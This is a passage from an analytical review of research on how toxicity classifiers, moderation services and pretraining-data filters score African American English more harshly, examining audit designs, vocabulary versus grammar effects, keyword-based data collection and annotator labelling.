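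Ghimire took 10,000 tweets that the dialect estimator scored above 80% for AAE and 10,000 that it scored above 80% for White-aligned English, then removed links, usernames and special characters. Nobody matched the two sets for topic, length or meaning, or labelled the tweets for toxicity. One AAE example is just "Smh" ("shaking my head"), while one White-aligned example celebrates a college football championship. The benchmark therefore cannot support Ghimire's statement that the model silences one group more for "saying the exact same thing in a different dialect". Matched pairs could support it, but the few in the teaching tool are not part of the benchmark.

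The figure "1.8 times more toxic" compares mean scores and doesn't describe a typical AAE tweet. Mean toxicity was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, a ratio closer to 1.9. But the median for AAE was only about 0.05, so at least half of the AAE tweets got very low scores, and a minority with high scores raised the mean.

The figure of 8.8 is much larger, but it compares two very small means, 0.046 and 0.005. The difference between them, 0.041, is less than a third of the difference in general toxicity, and a single word could account for much of it. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues counted, "n\*gga" was 2.1 percentage points more common in the AAE sample. If the same were true of Ghimire's data, and toxic-bert gave every tweet containing the word the maximum score of 1, the word alone would produce a difference of 0.021, about half of the total. That would still be a problem for people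 who use the word as a reclaimed slur, but correcting it might do little for the rest of the dialect.

Ghimire also plots a "false positive rate" for each threshold and finds it higher for AAE at all but the most extreme thresholds. The calculation treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so it actually measures the share of tweets flagged, as Ghimire largely acknowledges in the study's limitations. More narrowly, the benchmark does show that a classifier anyone can download gives higher scores to AAE tweets than to White-aligned ones, and that no ordinary choice of threshold removes the difference.

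### Beyond Twitter

All of these comparisons use tweets, and nearly all depend on the same dialect estimator. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) used a different measure of dialect on more varied text. They counted how many of the more than 1,800 entries in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of African American expressions, appeared in each text.

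The team tested three toxicity classifiers (Perspective, Unitary's Detoxify and a version called Detoxify Unbiased) and three sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob and Flair), which rate how positive or negative a text is. The written sample was 500 tweets, half of them in AAE according to the estimator. The spoken material consisted of automatic captions from 634 YouTube reviews of acclaimed films and transcripts of two sets of interviews, one with African American speakers from several regions and one with white speakers from central Ohio. Single-speaker film reviews were a sensible choice because they keep the subject and setting fairly constant.

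The most toxic fifth of tweets without any listed expression scored at least 0.25 on Perspective, while the most toxic fifth of tweets with one or more scored at least about 0.55. The result was much the same after the researchers removed texts with swear words.

One example shows that nonstandard spelling can be enough to raise a toxicity score. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Detoxify's score rose from 0.03 to 0.76, and even Detoxify Unbiased's rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Neither sentence contains a slur or a swear word, but a model that wasn't trained on "fuhgit" may treat it as a misspelling of one.

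Longer or ruder tweets are more likely to contain a listed AAE expression, so comparing tweets with and without one could mislead. Resende and colleagues therefore ran regressions that controlled for swear words, informal language and parts of speech. Perspective still gave higher scores to texts with more AAE expressions in all the settings they tested. On Twitter, the coefficient for AAE expressions was 0.22, compared with 0.86 for swear words, with both counts scaled to run from 0 to 1. For Detoxify Unbiased, the effect was significant for the film reviews and the interviews but not for Twitter. The two sentiment tools that rely on hand-written word lists, VADER and TextBlob, were less affected than the tools that learn from examples.

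The team also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. Among 568 such pairs from the film reviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more AAE expressions in 48% of cases and fewer in 37%. Among 243 pairs from the interviews, the figures were 77% and 12%. These figures combine results from all six tools. The researchers counted two sentences as similar if their similarity score was above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is identical, so many of the pairs probably have quite different meanings.

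A more basic problem is that the dictionary seems to measure AAE poorly. If it worked well, the count should be much higher for AAE speakers, but in the interviews it was about 0.96 expressions per sentence for African American speakers and 0.97 for the white speakers from Ohio. Even tweets in mainstream English averaged 1.04, against 1.49 for AAE tweets. The dictionary must match many words and phrases that everyone uses, some of them with an ordinary meaning. Resende and colleagues have good evidence that these tools rate certain expressions unfavorably, but it is less clear how much of this is a response to AAE.

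The practical effect also looks smaller outside Twitter. Detoxify's bias on the film reviews was statistically significant but negligible, and the researchers note that a threshold of 0.55 would hide much of the difference. People who review acclaimed films on camera are not typical of the users moderators deal with, so the Twitter results are probably a better guide to moderation.

### Commercial services

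The 2019 teams trained research classifiers that no platform is known to have used. The only commercial service Sap and colleagues tested was Perspective, which they queried in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset. In random samples of 100,000 ordinary tweets, the correlations were only 0.06 with AAE and 0.04 with the user being African American.

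Those low correlations are compatible with a serious disparity, though they don't prove one, because a correlation can understate a disparity when one group is small and flags are rare. Suppose AAE makes up 5% of tweets and a system flags 10% of AAE tweets and 5% of the others (the numbers are invented). AAE tweets are then twice as likely to be flagged, yet the correlation between dialect and flags is about 0.05.

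Evidence on more recent commercial services is thin. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Two of the researchers then classified the apparent cause of each error in 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged. They attributed 1% of Google's errors to dialect, 5% of Perspective's, 6% of Microsoft's, and 7% each of Amazon's and OpenAI's.

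These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates for AAE, so they don't show that dialect bias has become a minor problem. Google has the lowest share, but it flagged 76.8% of the harmless texts in one of the datasets, more than any other service. It could still be flagging a lot of harmless AAE. The researchers also counted slurs and reclaimed slurs as separate causes, so some AAE posts probably ended up in those categories. To measure a dialect gap, they would have needed to know how many harmless AAE texts each service passed. The OpenAI model they tested was older than Omni-Moderation.

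*HateCheck*, a set of short test sentences that Paul Röttger and others published in 2021, includes friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, such as a line in which the speaker professes love for his "n\*ggas". Two research models and two commercial services judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, and the commercial services did worst. The same systems judged harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite this contrast as evidence that systems judge the slur and miss how the speaker is using it. Their review, published in October 2026, still relies on the two 2019 studies for evidence of classifier bias against AAE.

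The audits use different measures, so the gaps in the following table are not on a common scale.

| Study | System | Design | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Neural classifier, Davidson dataset | False positive rates on labelled tweets | "Offensive": 46.3% for AAE, 9.0% for White-aligned English |
| Sap and colleagues | Neural classifier, Founta dataset | False positive rates on labelled tweets | "Abusive": 26.0% for AAE, 4.5% for White-aligned English |
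| Sap and colleagues | Both neural classifiers | Average probabilities by self-reported race | About 1.5 times higher for African American users |
| Davidson and colleagues | Five logistic regressions | Flag rates on unlabelled tweets | Ratios from 0.5 to 2.7, with AAE significantly higher in nine of 11 classes |
| Resende and colleagues | Perspective | Tweets with and without listed expressions | Top fifth starts at about 0.55 with them, 0.25 without |
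| Resende and colleagues | Six toxicity and sentiment tools | Loosely similar sentences with very different scores | Worse-scored sentence has more AAE expressions in 48% of film-review pairs and 77% of interview pairs |
| Ghimire | toxic-bert | Average scores on unmatched, unlabelled tweets | 1.8 times higher for toxicity, 8.8 times for identity hate, as published |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Five commercial services | Causes of false positives, classified by hand | Dialect behind 1% to 7% of errors, with no AAE–SAE comparison |

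## Which features of the text raise the score

A classifier might score AAE tweets higher because slurs and swear words are more common in them, or because it has learned to treat the dialect's grammar and spelling as signs of abuse. AAE speakers who never post those words have little risk of being flagged unless the grammar and spelling also raise the score, in which case even a harmless sentence such as "He late" could be flagged.

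### Tweets that share a word

Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by running their keyword comparison separately on tweets containing "n\*gga" and tweets containing "b\*tch". They expected the classifiers to treat "n\*gga" more harshly in white-aligned tweets and had no expectation about "b\*tch". The table gives the AAE flag rate divided by the white-aligned rate for the main classes.

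| Training dataset | Class | All tweets | With "n\*gga" | With "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta | Abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

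Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with "n\*gga", the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset called 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But it called nearly all the others offensive, so more than 99% of the tweets in both groups still got a negative label. The same is true of the Founta classifier. Because these classifiers flag almost every tweet that contains the word, a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that they have learned how AAE speakers use it. The word is also 15 times as common in the AAE tweets, so flagging it still affects AAE speakers more.

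The gap grew in one case, where the Founta classifier called 7.4% of AAE tweets with "b\*tch" hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. This difference could come from the surrounding dialect or from a second slur in the same tweets. The classifier calls more than 90% of tweets with "n\*gga" hateful, so that word would explain the whole difference if it appeared in about 5% of the AAE tweets with "b\*tch" and in none of the white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues do not report how often the two words occur together.

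Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the two words contribute to the gaps. Multiplying the share of each group's tweets that contain "n\*gga" by the Founta classifier's hate-speech rate for such tweets gives about 1.9 percentage points of its five-point gap, or nearly two-fifths. The result for hate speech in the Davidson dataset is similar. For the broader labels "offensive" and "abusive", the two words account for at most about a fifth of the gap.

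The remainder could come from other swear words, different subjects of conversation or the dialect itself. Davidson and colleagues suspect that more innocuous features of AAE contribute, but they did not examine which features raised their classifiers' scores.

### The vocabulary of tweets labelled abusive

In a later study, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) looked at the labels instead of the classifiers. They grouped the words of 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset into 30 topics. Their method treats each tweet as a mixture of topics, as the dialect estimator does, and also estimates how a topic's share changes with the tweet's label and AAE score.

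Only two topics were strongly associated with the label "abusive" or "hateful". One, which the researchers named "cursing", features "ass", "b\*tch" and "n\*gga". Its share of a tweet rose steeply with the AAE score, and at a score of about 0.8 its expected share was more than half. The other topic mixes personal attacks, angry outbursts and pornography, and in tweets labelled abusive its share fell as the AAE score rose. Most of the remaining topics had little connection with dialect.

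The researchers doubt that the typical "cursing" tweets they quote were meant as abuse. One complains about "ole dusty \*ss mississippi" and insults no person. But the same topic contained a racist imitation of AAE built from the slur and food stereotypes, so the topic's vocabulary alone does not distinguish speakers of the dialect from people mocking them.

These results favour vocabulary as the explanation, but the method could have found little else. Before fitting the model, Davidson and Bhattacharya removed very common words, which usually include *is*, *be* and *been*. They also removed every word that occurred in fewer than five tweets, which eliminated 57,392 of 65,961 distinct terms. These steps would have removed much of AAE's grammar and many of its rarer spellings. Any cues shared by the dialect estimator and the annotators would exaggerate the link further.

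### Replacing the profanity

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the part of the Founta dataset still on Twitter, then ran both on 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "man" for "n\*gga" or "butt" for "ass".

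| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Edited tweets | All 50,000 AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |
| Founta, hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The reduction of roughly 20 to 30% given in the paper's abstract matches the table only approximately, and only if read as percentage points. The share of tweets with either label fell from 98.6% to 66.0% for the Davidson classifier and from 95.7% to 56.5% for the Founta classifier. Profanity clearly matters a great deal, but both classifiers still flagged most of the edited tweets, more than twice as often as they flagged AAE tweets in general.

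Faulty editing explains some of this. When the researchers checked 50 edited tweets by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. If that rate holds for the whole sample, and the two classifiers flagged every badly edited tweet, they still flagged about 56% and 44% of the well-edited ones. Some of these may have been rude in other ways, but one classifier labeled "Nah you my man bruh" "offensive" and the other labeled it "abusive", although it expresses friendship and contains no profanity.

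Some substitutions also changed more than politeness. Replacing "b\*tches" with "people" in a complaint about untrustworthy women removed a gendered insult, and both classifiers then passed the tweet. A few edits had the opposite effect. For example, the Founta classifier moved 217 tweets from "abusive" up to "hate speech" after editing.

The experiment's main weakness is that Harris and colleagues did not edit any White-aligned tweets. Removing profanity should lower the scores of tweets in any dialect. The results therefore show how much profanity contributes to the scores of AAE tweets, but not how much it contributes to the gap between AAE and White-aligned English.

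### Grammar and spelling

Harris and colleagues also tested whether grammar had an effect. They listed phrases for four kinds of AAE feature and compared tweets containing those phrases with the full set of 50,000.

| Feature | Examples from the list | Tweets | Davidson, offensive | Founta, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | "we was", "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspectual markers | "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
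| Preverbal markers | "ain't", "she done" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Word order and agreement | "don't never", "he don't" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| All AAE tweets | | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |

The rates barely differ, and Harris and colleagues conclude that these four categories have little relationship to the classification. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because every tweet in the study had scored at least 0.9 for AAE. The study compared tweets with habitual *be* to other strongly AAE tweets, many of which must also have had dialect features. If the classifiers penalised all of them equally, the table would look the same.

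The phrase list also cannot detect a missing verb, as in "He late", and it includes "wanna" and "gonna", which speakers of most varieties of English use. Harris and colleagues recommend that future work compare AAE constructions directly with their SAE equivalents.

Other evidence suggests that something besides swearing raises scores. Resende and colleagues studied 500 tweets, half from an AAE sample and half from a mainstream one. Among tweets with similar counts of swear words, dictionary-listed AAE expressions and other features, those from the AAE half scored higher on all three toxicity classifiers. The coefficients for this difference were small, at 0.05 for Perspective, 0.13 for Detoxify and 0.08 for Detoxify Unbiased, compared with 0.86 to 1.28 for going from the fewest swear words in the sample to the most.

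The controls are imperfect because a general word list will miss some swear words that are common in AAE, as Harris and colleagues found with an earlier edition of the same software. Even so, the controlled results and the jump in scores for "Cant fuhgit you" make a small effect of spelling or grammar seem more likely than none. Vocabulary appears to have the larger effect, but no study here has measured both effects on matched AAE and SAE text.

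### Slurs and ordinary swearing

The results of *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) suggest that reclaimed slurs and profanity affect the score differently. The test included 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs and 100 harmless uses of profanity, such as swearing about a bad day. Ten trained annotators checked the test sentences, with five checking each one.

The team tested two BERT classifiers, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, along with SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service from Two Hat, and Perspective's score for identity attacks. It tested the commercial services in December 2020 and January 2021.

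| Sentences | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity, correctly passed | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs, correctly passed | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hateful slurs, correctly flagged | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. SiftNinja, for example, flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed slurs and half of the hateful ones. The mix of slurs may differ between the two tests, but a system that distinguished reclaimed from hateful uses would not produce this pattern. Röttger and colleagues infer that the models partly follow a crude rule that slurs are hateful. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small guard model released in 2025 still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

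The near-perfect results on profanity are compatible with Harris and colleagues' finding that replacing swear words removed so many flags, because the classifiers were trained to detect different things. Röttger and colleagues tested only for hate speech and counted the labels "offensive" and "abusive" as non-hateful. Harris and colleagues kept those labels, and the definitions they give for both include profanity. A classifier can therefore classify swearing as non-hateful and still flag it as offensive, in line with its training labels.

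The same choice affects the result for "n\*gga". The BERT classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled only 2 of the 19 harmless sentences containing the word as hateful, while the other three systems labelled all 19 as hateful. The classifier could still have labelled the other 17 "offensive", so the same training data could lead to far more flags on a platform that also acts on that label. The 19 sentences are a small part of the test, and most of the others involve words that gay people or women have reclaimed, so the overall scores reflect how the systems treat reclaimed slurs in general more than how they treat AAE.

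### When a word belongs to the dialect

If vocabulary does explain most of the gap, it is not obvious whether to call the result dialect bias, partly because of the term itself. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language software, observes that studies of AAE do not all mean the same thing by "racial bias".

One argument for calling it dialect bias is that the words are part of the dialect and are often harmless within it. Harris and colleagues describe both the reclaimed slur and an emphatic construction with "ass" as established features of AAE. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" acts as a pronoun, so removing the swear word also changes the grammar. When they changed "yo ass" to "yo butt" in one tweet, the Davidson classifier's label changed from hate speech to normal.

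According to Davidson and colleagues, Zeerak Waseem and others criticised the Davidson dataset in 2018 for allowing annotators to label "n\*gga" offensive, arguing that doing so is always problematic because AAE speakers use the word so widely.

Davidson and colleagues (Davidson had also led the work on that dataset) agree that a system should not penalise African Americans for using the word. But they object that the criticism leaves open what to do about other speakers, such as a white user who directs the word at a Black user. Their own figures imply that about 22,000 white-aligned tweets contain the word, nearly as many as the roughly 25,000 AAE-aligned ones, because the white-aligned collection is so much larger. Many of the 22,000 may be harmless, and Black users may have written some of them, but the text alone often doesn't show which.

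The objection is persuasive for slurs but weak for the rest of the vocabulary. "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless whoever writes it, and so is a dialect spelling of "forget". A false positive on either is an ordinary mistake about meaning, which can be corrected without knowing the author's race.

Exempting the disputed words would also leave some AAE speakers less protected. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people face harassment from inside the Black community as well as outside it. Some of that abuse will use the same words as friendly conversation, so a system that always allowed those words would miss it.

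## How the selection of training text links dialect to toxicity

Classifiers learn from their training data to give higher toxicity scores to some features of AAE. Some of the link between the dialect and toxicity enters that data when researchers choose which posts to collect, before anyone labels them.

### Collecting abuse by keyword

Researchers search for abuse by keyword because it is rare. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) estimate that abuse makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the kind. To find 1,000 examples of a kind that appears in 0.1% of tweets, a team would have to label about a million random tweets. But Founta and colleagues warn that choosing tweets by keyword biases the dataset.

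Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), for example, used the Hatebase list of terms twice to select tweets for the Davidson dataset, described in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They first found 33,458 Twitter users who had posted at least one listed term and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a listed term.

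At least three crowd-workers rated each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Of the 24,783 tweets in the public file, 19,190 are labelled offensive, 1,430 hate speech and 4,163 neither. The workers unanimously chose "hate speech" for only 1.3% of tweets, and the researchers took this as evidence that the Hatebase word list is imprecise. The list includes words that people mostly use harmlessly, such as "bird" and "charlie". *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives "India" as another example.

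This sampling also limits which harmless tweets enter the dataset. A harmless AAE tweet about somebody's job was left out unless it happened to contain a listed term, such as "bird", so the classifier is never trained on ordinary AAE conversation without listed terms.

AAE is nevertheless common in the dataset, because a random sample of keyword matches contains each keyword in proportion to how often people use it, regardless of how hateful it is. Davidson and colleagues explain in their 2019 audit that a few listed terms associated with AAE speakers were much more common on Twitter than the others.

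By their counts, roughly 46,500 tweets in the combined AAE-aligned and white-aligned collections contain "n\*gga", and 616 contain the spelling that ends in "-er", which is usually a racist insult. A random sample of tweets with either spelling would contain about 75 with the first for every one with the second. AAE-aligned tweets make up about 7% of the two collections but 53% of the tweets with "n\*gga" and about 21% of those with "b\*tch".

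The effect is visible in the finished dataset. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) counted 4,878 AAE tweets, about a fifth of the dataset. They used the standard dialect estimator but lowered its cut-off from the usual 0.8 to 0.6 to get more AAE tweets to study.

Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2017 that anyone who must use a word list should prefer a shorter, more precise one, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. A shorter list would probably return fewer harmless matches, but every tweet in the resulting dataset would still contain a word from the list.

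### A mostly random sample

Founta and colleagues tried to limit the bias by using keywords for only part of their data. They took 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over 11 days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They chose 70,000 at random and added 10,000 "boosted" tweets that software had rated strongly negative and that contained at least one word from Hatebase or a list of swear words. When they compared equal numbers of random and boosted tweets, almost half of all labels were abusive or hateful, and very few of those came from the random tweets.

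The two datasets are therefore made up very differently. The figures for the first version of the Founta dataset come from Halevy and colleagues, and those for the later version from Sap and colleagues.

| Label | Davidson (24,783 tweets) | Founta, first version (79,996) | Founta, later version (99,996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or hateful | 5.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Offensive or abusive | 77.4% | 12.6% | 27.2% |
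| Spam | not used | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Neither, normal or none | 16.8% | 66.0% | 53.9% |

The later version has 20,000 more tweets, roughly 18,000 of them abusive or hateful, judging by the percentages. The additions probably came from the boosted data that Founta and colleagues had said they planned to add. Studies that used the later version, including the one by Sap and colleagues, therefore used a less random sample than the original paper describes.

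Random sampling reduced the amount of AAE. Halevy and colleagues found only 1,265 AAE tweets in the Founta dataset, about 1.4% of the total, but annotators had labelled 84% of them toxic, compared with 26% of the other tweets. All of the toxic AAE tweets, just over 1,000, could have come from the boosted part of the sample, so the totals don't show how much of this difference is due to sampling and how much to annotators who misread harmless AAE.

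Weighting can correct the proportions in a sample that oversamples abuse. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) oversampled tweets that software classified as abusive, then gave them less weight in the analysis. As a hypothetical example, suppose such tweets are 5% of normal traffic but half of a sample. Each would count as 0.1 tweets, and each of the others as 1.9. This restores the true rate of abuse, but it can't add harmless AAE tweets to a sample that has very few.

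### What a classifier learns from the proportions

Halevy and colleagues also combined the Davidson and Founta datasets with two smaller ones. In the combined data, 94% of AAE posts and 36% of SAE posts had a toxic label. Their SAE group appears to contain every post that scored below the cut-off for AAE.

Many classifiers work with log-odds, which are easier to add up than probabilities. If p is the probability that a post is toxic, its log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)]. A value of zero means that toxic and harmless are equally likely. For the combined data:

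AAE: ln(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 2.75

SAE: ln(0.36 / 0.64) ≈ −0.58

To match the labels, a classifier given only a post's dialect would start every post at log-odds of −0.58 for toxicity. It would add 3.33 if the post is in AAE, which multiplies the odds of a toxic label by about 28.

Training pushes a model towards this rule because it lowers the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A common loss for a single post is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a model ignored dialect and gave every post the overall toxic rate of about 39%, its average loss on the AAE posts would be 0.91. Giving those posts 94% instead would lower the loss to 0.23. On SAE posts, changing the prediction from 39% to 36% lowers the loss only from 0.66 to 0.65, so almost all the reduction in loss from using dialect comes from predicting a higher chance of toxicity for AAE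 posts.

Real classifiers aren't given a post's dialect, but the dialect estimator shows that words like "finna" are enough to guess it. Posts also contain slurs and swear words, which account for some of the 3.33. If those words explained every toxic label, and the data contained plenty of AAE posts without them, training would tend to put the weight on the slurs and swear words and leave "finna" close to neutral. In the combined data, however, only about 370 AAE posts are labelled harmless, against more than 5,800 labelled toxic. Treating "finna" as slightly toxic therefore causes very few mistakes on this data, so training does little to correct it.

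Even a fraction of the 3.33 can matter. If a harmless post's other words give it log-odds of −2, its predicted probability of being toxic is 12%. Adding the full 3.33 for its dialect words would raise that to 79%, while adding a third of it would raise it to 29%. A score of 29% is below most thresholds, but a swear word could then more easily push the post over. The evidence that vocabulary matters more than grammar makes the smaller addition more plausible for a post without slurs, although nobody has measured it directly.

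### Why more of the same data does not help

Doubling a dataset by collecting more posts in the same way still leaves 94% of the AAE posts toxic and the log-odds at 2.75, so the model is trained on more examples of the same association.

Combining different datasets can even strengthen it, as the table shows.

| Data | AAE posts labelled toxic | SAE posts labelled toxic | Difference in log-odds |
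|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 98% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Founta | 84% | 26% | 2.7 |
| Four datasets combined | 94% | 36% | 3.3 |

The difference is larger in the combined data than in either of its two main sources. Nearly four-fifths of the AAE posts come from the Davidson dataset, where almost everything is labelled toxic, while most of the SAE posts come from the Founta dataset, where most posts are labelled non-toxic. AAE therefore helps predict which dataset a post came from, and hence its label.

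Halevy and colleagues found that a BERT classifier wrongly flagged 22.9% of harmless AAE tweets when they trained and tested it on the Founta dataset, and 30.0% when they used the combined data. For a simpler word-based model, the relative gap between dialects was smaller with the combined data. It flagged AAE tweets 2.9 times as often as SAE tweets, compared with 3.4 times as often with the Founta data. They conclude that a larger corpus is not a sufficient remedy, and propose a second classifier for AAE instead.

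These error rates are based on very few tweets, because the test sets have the same shortage as the training data. The Founta test set had about 17 AAE tweets labelled harmless and the Davidson test set about 13, so a single tweet changes the false positive rate by six to eight percentage points. The argument from proportions is therefore more reliable than the measured change.

Adding harmless AAE posts might help because it would directly lower the proportion of AAE posts that are toxic. Reducing that proportion from 94% to 36% in the combined data would require about 10,000 more harmless AAE posts, roughly 27 times as many as the data now contain. "Finna" would then appear in many posts labelled harmless, and treating it as a sign of abuse would raise the loss. This would work only if annotators recognised the posts as harmless. The added posts would also need to include friendly uses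 of "n\*gga" and "his ass", or the classifier would stop flagging the dialect's grammar but still flag its vocabulary.

### Blocklists and web text

Language-model moderators learn most of their English in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in a huge amount of unlabelled text. Some developers used word lists to filter this text and deleted pages that contained listed words, which left too little African American English (AAE) relative to other English. Researchers who instead used word lists to search for text collected too much AAE.

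*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, among them "n\*gga", and plain words such as "sex".

Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the highest-scoring of the dialect estimator's four categories, then compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of AAE pages, 32% of Hispanic-aligned pages and 6.2% of White-aligned pages. Only about 31% of the removed pages fell into groups with largely sexual content, while other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists when building datasets from the web.

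In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were AAE. The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity of AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that AAE made up 0.11% of pages in the version of C4 without the blocklist. In the other general-purpose collections they examined, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%.

These percentages are rough because the estimator was trained on tweets and performs poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics to judge 1,054 pages from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of pages with an AAE score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of pages scoring 0.9 or more. Many of the other high-scoring pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure is probably based partly on such pages, so the removal rate for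 real AAE could be higher or lower.

A second tool, which detects grammatical constructions, supports the direction of the finding. Every AAE construction it detects appears less often in the filtered version of C4. Copula absence, as in "He late", was the most common construction before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. The blocklist has no rule about grammar, so the filter must have removed examples of copula absence because listed words appeared on the same pages.

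Much of the AAE text that remains in filtered C4 is poor evidence of how AAE speakers write. The speakers judged that 51% of the pages with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-generated, and others were by companies imitating the dialect in advertising. About 12% of the pages classed as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.

### Current quality filters

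Developers now often use trained models to decide which pages to keep. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a typical sequence, in which one classifier removes text that isn't in English and another removes low-quality web text. Its quality filter used a very low threshold. Both steps could affect AAE. Blodgett and O'Connor found in 2017 that language-identification software was more likely to mistake AAE for another language.

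Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters of this newer kind, covering language, toxicity and quality. They took 235,490 web pages with an AAE score of at least 0.8 and the same number with an equally high White-aligned score. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE pages lower average scores, so those pages are less likely to be kept.

This is the broadest recent test, but it is weaker than the count suggests. The researchers compared average scores, so the result does not show how many pages each filter would remove at a developer's chosen threshold. More seriously, they found that fewer than a third of C4 pages with such high AAE scores contained any AAE features. If the web pages in this test are similar, some filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, as they should. The team also ran the filters on tweets, lyrics and interviews that more reliably contain AAE, but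 without an SAE comparison for each source.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect bias from filters fitted to Wikipedia. They keep text that resembles an encyclopaedia, which is mainly fairly formal SAE in the third person. The reasoning is plausible, but two of the three filters that did not favour White-aligned pages in the test by Deas and colleagues used Wikipedia as a model of good text. A filter's bias may depend as much on the text it learns to reject as on the text it learns to keep.

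Strict filtering may also be less necessary than developers have assumed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares standard filtering of web text with looser filtering and no filtering, and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. If so, developers could keep more text in African American English with little harm to the model.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, note that filtering out harmful text disproportionately removes writing by and about minorities, which can leave models worse at understanding their dialects. This poorer understanding would matter for moderation, apart from any negative associations that a model picks up in pretraining.

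However, looser filters can only keep text that is already online. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of interviews with AAE speakers higher than tweets or lyrics, but Deas and colleagues point out that these transcripts are scarce online. They suspect that the choice of sources affects the amount of AAE in a collection more than the choice of filter does.

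## How annotators label dialect they do not know

Adding harmless AAE posts to a training set helps only if annotators recognise them as harmless. The people who labelled the two main datasets may have known little about the dialect. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels or whether the workers understood English well enough. Workers in the United States labelled the Davidson dataset. Their instructions told them to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, not particular words, yet many labelled tweets containing "n\*gga" offensive.

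An annotator who labels a post in an unfamiliar dialect as offensive may have misread it, or may hold the considered view that a word in it is offensive whoever uses it. To test how much labels depend on what annotators know, Sap and colleagues primed annotators by telling them a post's likely dialect, or its author's likely race, before they labeled it.

### The priming experiment

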